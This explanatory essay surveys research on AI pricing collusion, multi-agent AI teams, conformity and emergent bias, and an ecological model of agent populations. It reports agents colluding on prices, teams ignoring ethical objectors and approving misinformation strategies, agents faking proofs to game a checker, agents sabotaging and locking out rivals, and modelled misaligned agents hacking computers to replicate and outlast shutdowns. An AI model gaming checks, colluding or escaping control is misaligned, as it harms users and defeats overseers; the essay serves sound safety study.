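An online marketplace can make price cuts more rewarding without inspecting any seller's program. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023), in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, studied rules that show a seller to more customers when it cuts its price. Suppose a platform promised every customer for five days to a shop that cut its price from £10 to £9, whatever its rival did. The shop would make £2,500 in that time instead of £1,500, and its rival could not retaliate until the five days were over.

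In theory, even simple rules of this kind can help customers a great deal, including when sellers are very patient and want to collude. Johnson and colleagues also simulated pricing algorithms, and the results suggested that the platform may need more complicated rules that take account of sellers' past behaviour and favour some over others. These rules made it harder for the algorithms to take turns at winning customers and share the profits. But such rules depend on a platform that controls which sellers customers see and wants low prices.

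Garra tested several remedies on the same agents, so the experiment comes closer to a direct test of the comparative claim. A warning in the instructions lowered prices but left some of them above the competitive level. Charging firms expected damages that grew with the harm from high prices brought prices close to that level. Adding a third seller that set prices at random had the strongest effect, pushing prices below the competitive benchmark for a market with such a seller. Changing the market therefore worked better than a warning, but Garra used only one model and did not compare what the remedies would cost. The damages also applied to individual firms, so the results do not show that rules on the parts are generally weak. *Institutional AI* reports another experiment with fines on AI firms that colluded.

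US lawmakers have mostly focused on software that competitors share. In 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, which sells rent-setting software, alleging that landlords used it to share confidential information and align their rents. San Francisco banned automated rent-setting the same year. Hartline, Wang and Zhang objected that a ban like this also excludes programs that would make the rental market more competitive. In June 2025 Seattle's council passed a ban with a $7,500 fine for each time a landlord uses such a service to help set a rent (Shelterforce, 2025).

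New York and California followed with state laws. New York's covers only rented housing, while California's covers every industry but does not directly ban pricing software, according to JD Supra's *New York Prohibits Use of Pricing Algorithms for Rent-Setting*. California's law, in force since January 2026, applies to any "common pricing algorithm", which PYMNTS describes as technology that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. It is illegal to use one as part of an agreement that restrains trade, and the law firm Squire Patton Boggs notes that coercing another firm to adopt one is a separate offence. Settlements have been narrower than New York's ban. For example, RealPage's settlement with Nevada still lets it develop the software but limits how it can use nonpublic data.

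Limits on shared data govern the dealings between sellers, and they could stop landlords from coordinating through a common supplier. They would do much less about the agents in Fish and colleagues' experiment, which needed only each other's past prices. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) examines an intermediate case, in which competing sellers rely on the same pre-trained model. California's definition might cover that model if it used competitors' prices. But sellers who each chose it independently, without agreement or coercion, probably would not have broken the law.

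## Do AI agents that behave well alone behave well in groups?

The agents in the pricing experiments were rivals, but companies more often use AI agents in teams. A manager agent splits up the job, and others search the web, write code or review the other agents' work. Developers mostly test how the underlying model behaves by itself. They might reasonably expect a team of well-behaved agents to do at least as well, since each agent can catch the others' mistakes.

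To test this expectation, researchers have to set a standard of good behaviour, then give the same job to a single agent and to a team running on the same model. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, using 12 tasks in which bad behaviour brought an advantage. Most of them work at Anthropic, and their standard was the published constitution that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models.

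### One agent against a team

In ten of the tasks, the AI acted as a consultancy advising a client on how to make more money or cut costs. Each task resembled a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a real organisation or person. The team members emailed each other, and one of them wrote the final proposal. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers gave the single agent a list of the team's roles and asked it to simulate a team discussion before writing.

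One client was a bank that wanted to raise its lending profits by 25 percent. Its most profitable customers were often poorer households and members of certain minorities, who extended their loans or paid late fees. A single agent refused to help target these people and proposed fairer loans and financial education instead. It scored 7 out of 7 for ethics and 2 out of 7 for business value. A team of agents proposed to find such customers by looking for areas with household incomes below $45,000. Some of its members had raised ethical concerns, but these led only to a plan to prepare documents defending the strategy to regulators. The team scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business value.

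The other two tasks involved writing software. One program had to get as many views as possible by recommending 50 news articles from a collection in which false stories tended to attract more views. The other had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

With Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, the teams did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on the ethical ones. The researchers could measure the software results directly by running each program and counting the false stories or the missed cases of sepsis. For the consultancy proposals they relied on an AI grader, which might have rewarded cautious wording. They therefore asked crowdworkers, who were not experts in ethics, to rate 74 of the proposals by what would happen if the client carried them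 out. The researchers did not tell them which proposals came from teams. On a scale from 0 to 1, the crowdworkers gave the teams an average of 0.38 and the single agents 0.72. The AI grader's averages were 0.42 and 0.85, so it may have overstated the gap somewhat.

Single agents also refused the work more often, and refusals received a perfect ethics score. But when Shen and colleagues excluded refusals, about 78 percent of the gap remained.

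These results are good evidence for the weak claim, because the researchers used the same standard and the same model throughout. But the single agents were far from perfect (human raters gave them an average of 0.72), so Großmann's objection that no earlier group experiment started with perfectly aligned agents applies here too. Still, a company that tested only a single agent would have greatly overestimated how well the team behaved.

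### How a team loses an objection

Shen and colleagues found two main problems when they read the transcripts. The manager agent divided the job into narrow tasks, and any ethical limit it did not write into a task tended to disappear. Agents with broad roles raised concerns about the proposals, but those that only had to search the web or project the finances usually did their part without considering whether the plan was acceptable. In the news task, single agents mostly combined an AI model's predictions with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, while teams mostly used the predictions alone.

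The teams also ignored members that objected. In the consultancy, agents with ethical concerns emailed their colleagues, who carried on with their own tasks and then stopped writing to the objectors. In one run of the news task, an agent designed a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had built a more balanced system, but it approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict. Simple forms of review did not make teams behave as well as single agents. Shen and colleagues suggest that having a reviewer may even make the other agents less careful, because each can assume that ethics is somebody else's job.

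How often a team stops harmful projects can depend heavily on how it handles a refusal. Suppose an agent working alone refuses half of all harmful projects. Five such agents, deciding independently, would stop 97 percent of them if any member could veto a project, but only 3 percent if work continued until all five had refused. Shen's consultancies were closer to the second arrangement, because willing members worked around the unwilling ones. However, a veto could also let one overcautious agent block a good project.

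The transcripts are weaker evidence than the scores because they show that teams dropped objections, but not how much better the proposals would have been if the teams had listened to them.

### A newer model and other companies' models

Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released later in 2025. The table shows how far the teams' average ethics score fell below that of single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

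| Setting | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |

The gap nearly closed in the consultancy and sepsis tasks. These teams also lost most of their business advantage, which suggests that much of it had come from ignoring the standard. But a few consultancy teams still produced proposals with very low ethics scores when the client wanted to influence an election or open a car plant.

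In the news task, the new model raised the scores of single agents and teams by about the same amount, 0.21, so the gap between them did not change. A team running on Opus 4.5 did better than a single agent running on Opus 4.1, which a developer who cares about the absolute level of harm could count as a success. But testing a single agent would still have made the team look better than it was.

The OpenAI models showed no general gap between single agents and teams. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics both alone and in teams. GPT-5-mini's agents often failed to format their emails correctly, so its teams were frequently worse at business as well. Because it would be unfair to judge OpenAI's models only by Anthropic's constitution, the researchers built another grader from OpenAI's published specification. Under that grader, single agents and teams scored differently in only some scenarios. The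 largest difference was in the bank scenario, where the single agent scored 1.4 points higher on the seven-point scale. Shen and colleagues claim only that some models behave worse in teams in realistic situations.

This experiment gives the comparative claim little support. Across 90 consultancies, the researchers varied the number of agents from 3 to 16, the mix of roles and the rules about who could email whom, with little effect on the gap. Replacing the model had a large effect in two of the three settings. Bajaj and colleagues, by contrast, found that changing only the order in which agents spoke could shift the agents' loan decisions considerably. None of the common team structures that Shen and colleagues sampled was designed to give an objection any force, so their results are little evidence of what a structure built for that purpose could do.

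### When agents follow the majority

The agents in a consultancy exchange long emails, which makes it hard to say exactly how they influence each other. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* reports a much simpler experiment, typically with 50 agents running on the same model. Each agent supports one of two opinions, such as globalism or nationalism. A computer repeatedly picks an agent at random, shows it a list of the others' opinions, and asks which opinion it wants to support. The agents don't argue, and they remember nothing between turns, not even their own previous answer.

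The researchers tested nine language models on 100 pairs of opinions. In nearly every case, one formula described how likely an agent was to choose the first opinion:

P(m) = ½(tanh[b(m + h)] + 1)

Here m is the first opinion's lead, the share of agents who support it minus the share who support the other, and runs from −1 to 1. The pull of the majority is b, and the agent's own leaning is h, which is positive if the agent favours the first opinion. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so P lies between 0 and 1. If b is 0, the agent in effect tosses a coin. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others and with any outside magnetic field.

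The table shows what happens if b is 2 and the agents lean towards the first opinion, either weakly (h = 0.1) or more strongly (h = 0.3).

| Agents supporting the first opinion | Chance that the next agent chooses it, h = 0.1 | Chance that the next agent chooses it, h = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 of 50 (50%) | 60% | 77% |
| 20 of 50 (40%) | 40% | 60% |
| 10 of 50 (20%) | 12% | 23% |
| 5 of 50 (10%) | 6% | 12% |
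| 2 of 50 (4%) | 4% | 8% |

Support for an opinion tends to grow when an agent's chance of choosing it is higher than the share of agents who already support it. With the weaker leaning, a group that starts evenly split moves towards the first opinion. But 20 supporters is a tipping point, below which support tends to fall. A group that starts with 10 supporters settles at about two, even though every agent leans towards the first opinion. With the stronger leaning, an agent's chance of choosing the first opinion is always higher than its current share of supporters, so the group recovers from any starting point.

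For b = 2, the dividing line is at h ≈ 0.27. An agent with that leaning would choose its favoured opinion about 74 percent of the time if the others were evenly split, so a group can stay stuck against quite a clear preference. In general, when b is above 1, a group can get stuck if h is smaller than

√(1 − 1/b) − (1/b) artanh √(1 − 1/b)

where artanh reverses tanh. At this value of h, the stuck state and the tipping point merge and disappear. If b is 3, the limit rises to 0.43, because a stronger pull can overcome a stronger leaning. If b is 1 or less, the pull is too weak to hold any group against its leaning. A small group can also escape by chance, though this may take a very long time.

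The researchers checked the formula by starting groups with about 95 percent of the agents on the side the group did not favour. It correctly separated most of the groups that stayed on that side from those that returned to the one they favoured. By this measure, groups could get stuck on more than 60 percent of the opinion pairs with Google's Gemma 3 27B, about 60 percent with a small Gemini model and about 30 percent with GPT-5-mini. Gemma groups always returned to supporting renewable energy over fossil fuels, however large the opposing majority at the start. On other questions, temporarily adding agents that never changed their opinion could shift a group permanently, which means these groups had alternative stable states, like the budworm forest.

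In this study, a group counts as "misaligned" if it settles on the opposite of what it would have chosen from an even start. This includes a group that leaned towards tea but got stuck on coffee, which is not a safety failure. On many of the political questions, it is unclear which answer a developer would want. The setting is also extremely artificial. Each agent gets only a list of 49 opinions and an instruction to choose one, so it has little to go on except the majority. Agents that could discuss the evidence might conform less, or more.

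A regulator could learn a lot here by inspecting one agent. The formula describes how a single agent responds to a list, so the regulator could show the agent invented lists with different majorities and calculate b and h. This would not reveal where a real group would start, which can determine where it ends up. The result is therefore evidence against testing agents with no group, real or simulated, but weaker evidence against testing them one at a time.

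### A preference that no agent started with

A group can also develop a preference that its members did not have at the start. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, later published in *Science Advances*), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had 24 agents play a naming game. In each round, two randomly paired agents each picked a name from a list of ten letters. They gained points if they picked the same letter and lost points if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five rounds but was never told that it belonged to a larger group.

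The groups nonetheless agreed on a single letter, usually within about 15 rounds of play across the population. Over many runs, some letters won much more often than others, even though all the letters were equally good. In some cases the agents had preferred those letters from the start. But Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents showed no significant preference among the ten letters in their first choice, yet their groups still favoured particular letters.

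To find the cause, Ashery and colleagues cut the list to two letters. An agent that had just matched its partner almost always kept its letter, and one that had failed almost always switched. By the third round, however, the agents treated the two letters differently. In one test with the letters M and Q, agents that had failed to match twice, with the partners swapping letters after the first failure, chose M 85 percent of the time. Agents with the same history but with M and Q exchanged chose Q only 45 percent of the time. The group's early successes then reinforced this small asymmetry until all the agents used the same letter.

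The bias came from the individual agents, but only from how they reacted to certain experiences. Asking a new agent to pick a letter would therefore not reveal it. An inspector could find it by giving the agent the right invented history, as the researchers did, but there may be too many histories to try. With ten letters, each round has 100 possible outcomes, so a memory of five rounds can take ten billion forms.

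A preference for the letter M is harmless, and the experiment doesn't show that groups develop harmful preferences the same way. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue that such experiments are only partial models of a society. They say a real society of agents would need a large population whose members have their own objectives, are free to act, are bound by rules and keep dealing with each other. Ashery's agents were nearly identical and could disagree only about a letter. Shen's teams would not qualify as a society either, because all their agents served a single project.

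### Groups with different facts or conflicting goals

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test closer to the problems that groups face at work. Four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but facts known only to individual agents showed that the other was better. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The groups could have pooled the same facts in discussion, but with most models they chose correctly in only 17 to 36 percent of cases, which is worse than tossing a coin, because they relied on the facts that all their members already knew. Human groups often make the same mistake. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5, a much stronger model, were right about 85 percent of the time.

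Copies of the same model also tend to make the same choices. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their version of a program the same name. That was only inconvenient, but similar behaviour caused trouble when agents shared a computer system that could handle only a limited number of jobs. They all sent requests constantly to try to get ahead, and in one run the system accepted 117 of their 2.4 million requests. A single agent might have done the same thing without harm. The example of the five agents that decide independently is therefore too optimistic about vetoes, because if one copy of a model misses a danger, the others may well miss it too.

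Anthropic also asked three agents to convert the same program, each into a different programming language, without telling them about each other. Each user's request was reasonable, but the agents could not all succeed. They soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most of the conflicts ended by force or were never settled. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of the 120 runs ended in a truce, though the strongest models often locked the others out first. Anthropic concludes that neither greater intelligence nor the alignment of individual agents automatically produces good coordination.

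Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, studied a wider range of problems, 15 in all. They kept the agents' roles and goals the same and changed only things like who could communicate with whom, so they could attribute differences in the results to the interactions. In some tests, the group gradually adopted the majority's view, even when its moderator had started out disagreeing with it. In others, agents abandoned a plan that met the required standards because an agent with apparent authority preferred a different one. Teams with fixed roles did worst when their instructions were moderately ambiguous, because the agents' attempts to adapt clashed with their assigned roles. Agents followed the instructions when they were clear, and worked out their own arrangement when they were very vague.

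Huang and colleagues write that existing safeguards on individual agents cannot prevent these failures by themselves. For example, they found that agents told to behave fairly or not to collude often kept exploiting the situation when they benefited from it and nothing in the environment stopped them. This is a good reason to distrust simple warnings, but it does not establish the strong claim, which would also have to hold for better training and any other rule imposed on an agent.

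### Cheats and objectors

In the experiments so far, objectors were mostly too few or too easily ignored to matter. A Google DeepMind study, which Clark describes in *Import AI 472*, had many more objectors. The researchers gave 71 mathematical problems to 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents could post on a public board and message each other privately, and each accepted proof went into a library they could all read. The researchers told them that proofs had to be genuine and that any agent that tried to bypass the checks would get no credit.

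In the first hour, the agents correctly solved 37 problems. Then one of them found a way to get false proofs past the automatic checker. Others learned the method through the library and later through messages, and within 27 minutes the checker had accepted false proofs for the remaining 34 problems.

Only 14 of the agents cheated, nine readily and five after some hesitation. Some of those who gave in had seen false proofs accepted and decided that the warning was a bluff. Others had been working honestly on a problem when they saw a cheat claim it with a fraction of the effort. An accepted proof removed the problem from the pool, so honest agents could not simply ignore the cheats.

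Another 24 agents refused to cheat and tried to stop it. One announced that it would do no more proofs until the organisers restored the integrity of the contest. Another denounced the results on the public board, and several sent reports explaining how to repair the checker. None of this worked because nobody read the reports during the run, and the agents had no way to challenge a false proof or remove it from the library. The other 62 agents never found out about the cheating.

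Most agents knew nothing about the cheating, and the objectors outnumbered the cheats, so the cheats were not following a majority. A small minority was enough because the checker accepted its work and its gains came at everyone else's expense. The five agents that first held back and later cheated are the most useful evidence for the weak claim, since the behaviour of others seems to have changed theirs. The nine that cheated readily had a fault of their own, which tests on single agents might have revealed if the checker in those tests had the same weakness.

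The group's influence is just as hard to separate from the agents' own faults in the July 2026 incident, when OpenAI agents under evaluation coordinated without being told to and caused real harm. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Will Anderson thinks the group made the agents' individual failings worse. But Anderson notes that the agents that joined in had probably already been looking for ways to cheat, and that OpenAI was using models with weakened refusals.

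Large groups can also succeed at difficult work. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,000 agents produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. One agent led and 999 helped, so they were not competing for credit as the DeepMind agents were. Each worked in a separate environment with no internet access, and an automatic filter checked every command before it ran.

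An earlier team at Anthropic had first failed at the same proof because its agents lost track of what the others were doing. It succeeded after moving to a platform that recorded which parts of the proof still needed work. The 1,000 agents ran on a newer model and succeeded with an ordinary shared database instead. The better model apparently made some of the platform's help with coordination unnecessary, but the comparison is imperfect because the later team also started with a list of intermediate steps and 47 results that the earlier team had already proved.

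## How far do lessons from ecology carry over to AI agents?

Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem used 1,000 agents, and OpenAI has run about 10,000 at once on a fluid flow problem. Ecologists have modelled large populations for about a century, so their work is an obvious place to look for ideas about governing groups this big.

People apply ideas from one field to another either because two systems obey the same equation or because they merely look alike. When the equation is the same, a result proved for one system holds for the other if its assumptions do. Lux defended applying ecology to banking on the first ground, arguing that parts with similar connections may behave similarly even in very different fields. But using a shared equation still requires numbers. Johnson pointed out that Haldane and May had borrowed a financial model whose creators had warned that its relevance to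 real markets depended on estimates that would be hard to make.

*The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of AI risk from ecologists' models of populations and ecosystems. These indicators are useful only if someone can measure their inputs, so a term like "birth rate" has to correspond to something countable in a group of agents. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) sets out such a correspondence in detail.

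### A population that grows only once it is large enough

Their model concerns misaligned agents that break into computers and use them to run more agents. In each round, all N agents work together on one attempt, which succeeds with probability p(N). If it succeeds, the group gains κ new agents for each one it already has. Whether or not it succeeds, a fraction μ of the agents disappears, perhaps because they run out of computing time or somebody shuts them down. The average change per round is therefore

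N[κp(N) − μ]

and the population grows if p(N) is above μ/κ.

If the agents worked separately, each one's chance of success would not depend on how many others there were. Groups of every size would grow, or groups of every size would shrink, and a laboratory could find out which by testing a single agent. Agents that collaborate can explore more ways into a system and share what they find, so a larger group is more likely to succeed. Crawley and Tanaka assume that

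p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N₀/N)^β

where p₀ is the success rate of a group of N₀ agents that the laboratory has tested, and β measures how much collaboration helps. In their example, a group of 16 succeeds 10 percent of the time and β is 0.035, so doubling the group lowers its chance of failure only from 90 percent to about 88. The table adds the assumptions that a success doubles the population (κ = 1) and that a fifth of the agents disappear each round (μ = 0.2).

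| Agents | Chance of success | Average change per round |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | −10% |
| 100 | 15.6% | −4.4% |
| 463 | 20% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 22.1% | +2.1% |
| 10,000 | 28.2% | +8.2% |

A laboratory that tested 16 of these agents would see them dying out, but 1,000 of the same agents would multiply. Shutting down 60 percent of the 1,000 would be enough to stop them from multiplying, but shutting down half would not, because the remaining 500 would grow in number again.

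In an *Allee effect*, individuals do better in company. The effect is strong if a population below a certain size dies out, and weak if even a small population can grow. In 1932 Allee and Bowen found that goldfish exposed to colloidal silver survived longer in a group than alone, which showed the benefit of company but not that a population needs a minimum size to survive.

Conservationists worry about the threshold because a rare species can become too rare to recover, but it gives anyone trying to contain AI agents a safety margin. Biologists have considered using similar thresholds to contain gene-edited species. Unlike goldfish, agents can also increase their numbers by recruiting systems that are already running, as happened in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI.

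The most questionable assumption is probably that the gain from a success is proportional to the size of the group. This makes sense if one break-in lets every agent set up new agents in parallel. But if each break-in made room for 50 new agents, however many took part, and the other numbers stayed the same, the population would settle at about 30 agents, and a group of 10,000 would shrink. Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge that a shortage of computers would change their result, and that larger groups may be easier to detect.

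They also tried other assumptions about how well large groups work together. If a shared communication channel limits the group's useful work, the threshold in one example rises to about 550, and no population grows if β is below about 0.026. If large groups hinder their own work, only populations between about 761 and 2,610 grow. A population that starts above 761 settles at about 2,610, while a smaller one dies out, so the model has two alternative stable states, much like the budworm forest.

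There is little public evidence about the real value of β. OpenAI has published results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents on a test of exploiting known software flaws, which is a different task from setting up new agents. Crawley and Tanaka fitted β to these results at five settings and got values from 0.025 to 0.069. They treat this only as a consistency check because each fit used three data points. In their example, the threshold would be about 1,780 agents with the lowest value and about 90 with the highest. The model is therefore a good reason to look for a threshold, but researchers can't yet use it to predict how many agents it would take to reach one.

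Crawley and Tanaka recommend *population pacing*, in which a laboratory gradually increases the number of agents in a controlled environment, measures how their success rate changes, and keeps deployments below the estimated threshold. The laboratory would have to repeat this for every new model, because more capable agents lower the threshold. The rule would apply to individual laboratories but be based on a whole population, like a catch limit that depends on how many boats are fishing.

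Better defences would also help. In the example, increasing losses from 20 to 30 percent a round would raise the threshold from 463 agents to about 21,000.

The agents in the model try to break into computers from the start, so it is not an example of sound parts forming an unsound whole. It still has practical relevance for people who already test agents in groups, because their test groups may be too small.

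### Principles for regulators

In *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) draw broader lessons, many of them from public health and environmental policy. They want regulators to be able to act early, because a lockdown does much more good before a disease has spread. Regulators also need to act at scale. If a widely used stock-trading tool had a flaw, human inspectors might not keep up with all the firms using it, so automated oversight could become necessary despite its risks.

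Kolt and colleagues also want rules to change as new information arrives, as they do in the adaptive management of natural resources. They observe that existing AI frameworks generally don't specify what information would lead to a change, but they think open-ended standards may work better than detailed rules written to cover every case. Bank supervisors found it hard to use this kind of discretion during a boom, which is a reason for caution.

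Kolt and colleagues' last principle concerns how much evidence a regulator needs before acting. In a preprint of their paper, *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025), they argue that the costs of delay often multiply while the costs of early action often just add up. Suppose a fault would do £1 million of damage in its first week and twice as much each week after that, and a precaution costs £1 million a week. Over ten weeks, the damage would total £1,023 million and the precaution would cost £10 million, so the precaution would be worth paying for even if the chance that the fault was real were only 1 percent. If somebody would stop the fault after four weeks anyway, the damage would be £15 million and the precaution would cost £4 million, so the chance would have to be at least 27 percent. The argument therefore depends on how long the damage would keep doubling. They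 suggest looking at how closely an AI system connects to others, since a system in a closed environment is likely to pose less risk.

*Agents in a Tangled Bank* (Torrance and Tomlinson, 2025, FIU Law Review) argues that AI agents live in ecosystems made up of other agents, people, institutions, plants and animals. Drawing on environmental law, it calls for rules on the whole system as well as on individual agents. It also looks at how the law already deals with humans, corporations and animals, which are autonomous too. The comparison with animals raises the question of who is responsible for an AI agent, because a dog usually has an owner who must answer for it, a wild fox does not, and AI agents could end up in either position.

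### How AI agents differ from wild species

Like the dog, most AI agents have someone a regulator can address, namely a maker and usually an operator who pays to run them. This is a large advantage over managing budworms, but a maker cannot recall a model that anyone can download. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes the scholar Shruti Rajagopalan, who points out that nonhuman legal persons such as corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can find and replace. AI agents sometimes act with no identifiable human in that role.

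Agents can also be copies of one another, which makes them easier to study than ecosystems. Törnberg's proposed experiments on matched populations rely on this. The ecologists who disagreed about Macquarie Island's cats had no matching island to compare it with.

But copies can fail together. If 100 agents each have a 1 percent chance of missing a danger, one of them misses it on average. When the agents fail independently, the others can usually raise the alarm, but if they all respond identically, there is a 1 percent chance that nobody does. Real copies fall in between, like the DeepMind agents, which ran on the same model but split over whether to cheat.

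Copying also makes agents harder to count. *How to Count AIs*, a legal article, notes that AIs can copy, split and merge, and that a "single" agent is often several instances running on more than one model. Crawley and Tanaka count a controller and its helpers as one agent if they act as one system. A regulator who limited the number of agents would need a similar definition, and companies would have a reason to arrange their agents so that fewer counted.

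Recording what agents do should be much easier than tracking fish. Srinivasan (2026) describes shared technical conventions for tracing agents' actions, tool calls and decision points, as well as work by the US standards agency NIST on how to identify agents. But regulators can use a company's logs only if they have access to them. *Governance & Regulation*, an online review, reports that the 2025 AI Agent Index examined 30 deployed systems and found that most of their developers shared little information about safety.

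An AI company has more control over its models than wildlife managers have over rabbits, because it can alter or withdraw every copy that it hosts. It can also return a group of agents to an earlier state, as Fish and colleagues did in their pricing experiment. This ought to make hysteresis less of a problem than it was for Yellowstone's willows. However, resetting an agent does not undo its effects outside the system, such as the publication of patient records.

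AI agents change quickly, which mostly makes them harder to control. Fisheries scientists can use decades of catch data to estimate how a stock will respond, but a measurement of an AI model may be out of date within weeks. Johnson's objection to using food-web models for finance also applies here, since agents and the links between them can change at the same time. However, this speed could let researchers repeat an experiment many times with different rules. The willow experiment in Yellowstone took 20 years, while the DeepMind agents' cheating was over in 27 minutes.

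Rabbits can evolve resistance to a virus but can't anticipate its release, whereas AI agents and the companies that run them may anticipate a rule and work around it. Paz (2025), in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, describes firms that restructure how they make decisions to avoid regulatory thresholds. But deterrence also depends on anticipating a penalty, so fines might work on companies even though they could never work on fish.

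Ecosystems have no owner and no set purpose, which is why cod crews and capelin crews can disagree about what good management is. A company's team of agents has an owner and a purpose, so someone can define failure and has the authority to stop the work. This advantage shrinks when agents from many companies interact in a market, because no one owns the market and the companies want different things from it.

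### Shared equations and mere resemblance

The best example of an equation that carries over to AI agents is the physics formula for magnets, which also describes how agents follow a majority. The population model has an equation too, but very few measurements support it so far.

We can treat feedback in the same way. Kolt and colleagues give the example of algorithms whose house price predictions influence actual prices, which then affect the next predictions. Suppose each 1 percent rise in predicted prices leads to a further rise of 0.6 percent in the next prediction. The rises then shrink each time, and an initial rise of 1 percent adds up to 2.5 percent in total. If each 1 percent led to a further 1.1 percent, the rises would keep growing until something else stopped them. Epidemiologists use the same arithmetic to work out whether an outbreak will spread, and May's stability condition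 also separates disturbances that fade from those that grow. The method carries over to AI, but the multiplier, here 0.6 or 1.1, has to come from data on the particular market. The lesson about correlated failure relies even less on ecology, because it follows from probability theory whether the identical things are banks, potato plants or agents.

Paz makes a stronger claim for a comparison between AI regulation and efforts to stop students dropping out of university. Paz calls the match "not merely analogical" because the two systems share five properties, including feedback, emergence and strategic adaptation. But a list of shared properties does not predict how either system will respond to a rule. A room with a thermostat and Yellowstone's streams both have feedback, yet the room is easy to control and the streams proved hard to repair. Paz's advice to simulate a rule before adopting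 it is sensible, but it does not depend on the comparison with student dropout.

Other comparisons are metaphors. An opinion piece in GeekWire (2026) likens the rapid adoption of AI in business to removing a load-bearing layer from an ecosystem too fast. To base a policy on this comparison, policymakers would have to identify the layer and work out how fast is too fast.

*A synergistic future for AI and ecology* suggests that AI researchers could learn to build more robust systems by studying the resilience of ecosystems, where several species can often perform the same role. This could be good advice for designing a hospital's software, but it would be bad to apply it to the agents in Crawley and Tanaka's model, where a resilient population is one that survives attempts to shut it down.

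## When do rules on the parts suffice?

May's species, the three judges and the hospital's agents all passed tests that guaranteed nothing about the whole. Engineers need better tests, because different teams build the parts of an aircraft or a large program, and nobody could try every combination. They have found some tests on single parts that guarantee a property of the whole. Some environmental and public health rules work for similar reasons, although their guarantees are looser.

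### Parts that cannot create energy

One of these tests is *passivity*. *Introduction to Passivity-based Control* (2026) explains that a part is passive if it cannot generate energy. Such a part never gives out more energy than it has stored or received. Springs and weights are passive, but a motor that draws on the mains is not.

Suppose someone stretches a spring with a weight on the end, storing 6 joules in it, and lets go. The energy then moves back and forth between the spring and the weight. At one moment the spring may have 2 joules and the weight 4, but the total never exceeds 6. Friction gradually reduces the total, so the swings shrink until the weight stops.

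The general proof also works by adding stored energies. Let S be the energy stored in a part, u its input and y its output, chosen so that uy is the power flowing in. For the weight, the input is a force and the output is its velocity. The part is passive if

dS/dt ≤ uy

Now join two passive parts in *negative feedback*. The first part's output becomes the second's input (u₂ = y₁), and the second's output returns to the first with its sign reversed (u₁ = −y₂). For the two together,

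d(S₁ + S₂)/dt ≤ u₁y₁ + u₂y₂ = −y₂y₁ + y₁y₂ = 0

The total stored energy therefore cannot rise, however complicated the parts are. If both parts also lose energy whenever they are away from rest, the total keeps falling until the system settles. The joined pair is also passive, so an engineer can attach more parts in the same way.

The engineer must still know how the parts connect. Without the minus sign, the last line would be 2y₁y₂ instead of zero, and the energy could grow. In larger networks, according to *Modeling of Physical Network Systems* (2015), adding the energies works if the links are balanced, meaning that the total strength of each part's incoming links equals that of its outgoing links. If the links are not balanced, it generally fails. Engineers can sometimes make the proof work by weighting the parts' energies differently, but they need to know the network to calculate the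 weights.

The connections between species matter just as much in May's model. If the effects of any two species on each other were always equal and opposite, the correlation ρ between those effects would be −1, and the left-hand side of the stability condition, s√(SC)(1 + ρ) < d, would be zero. Any number of self-regulating species would then form a stable community.

Many practical systems are not passive, as *A Feedback Stability Theorem for Frequency-dependent Compensation* (2026) acknowledges. Engineers can use a surplus of passivity in one part to make up for a shortage in another, but they then have to consider the two together. They have less freedom if they don't know what a part will be connected to, as with a robot that may touch unfamiliar objects. *The converse of the passivity and small-gain theorems for input-output maps* (2017) proves that a part must itself be strictly passive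 to be stable with every strictly passive partner.

Passivity is one of several such tests. Another, the small-gain theorem, guarantees stability if a signal always comes back weaker after a trip around the loop. If one part multiplies signals by at most 0.5 and the other by at most 1.5, each trip leaves at most 75 percent of the signal, so the signal fades. *A Generalized Stability Theorem for Interconnections of Dissipative Behaviors* (2026) derives versions of the passivity and small-gain results from a single theorem, but an engineer still has to specify the kind of connection before using that theorem.

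### Checking programs one at a time

Software engineers cannot usually add up energies, but they can write down what one program needs from another. This is the idea behind *assume-guarantee reasoning*, which would have caught the problem with the hospital's two agents, one that could read patient records and one that could send email. An engineer using this method would first write an assumption about what passes between them, namely that no message to the email agent contains a patient record. The engineer would then check two things:

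1. If the email agent never receives a record, it never sends one out.
2. The reading agent never passes a record to the email agent, whatever the email agent does.

If both are true, the two agents cannot leak a record together, even though nobody has examined them together. The reading agent passed the old test because it had no email. It would fail the second check if it shared records freely.

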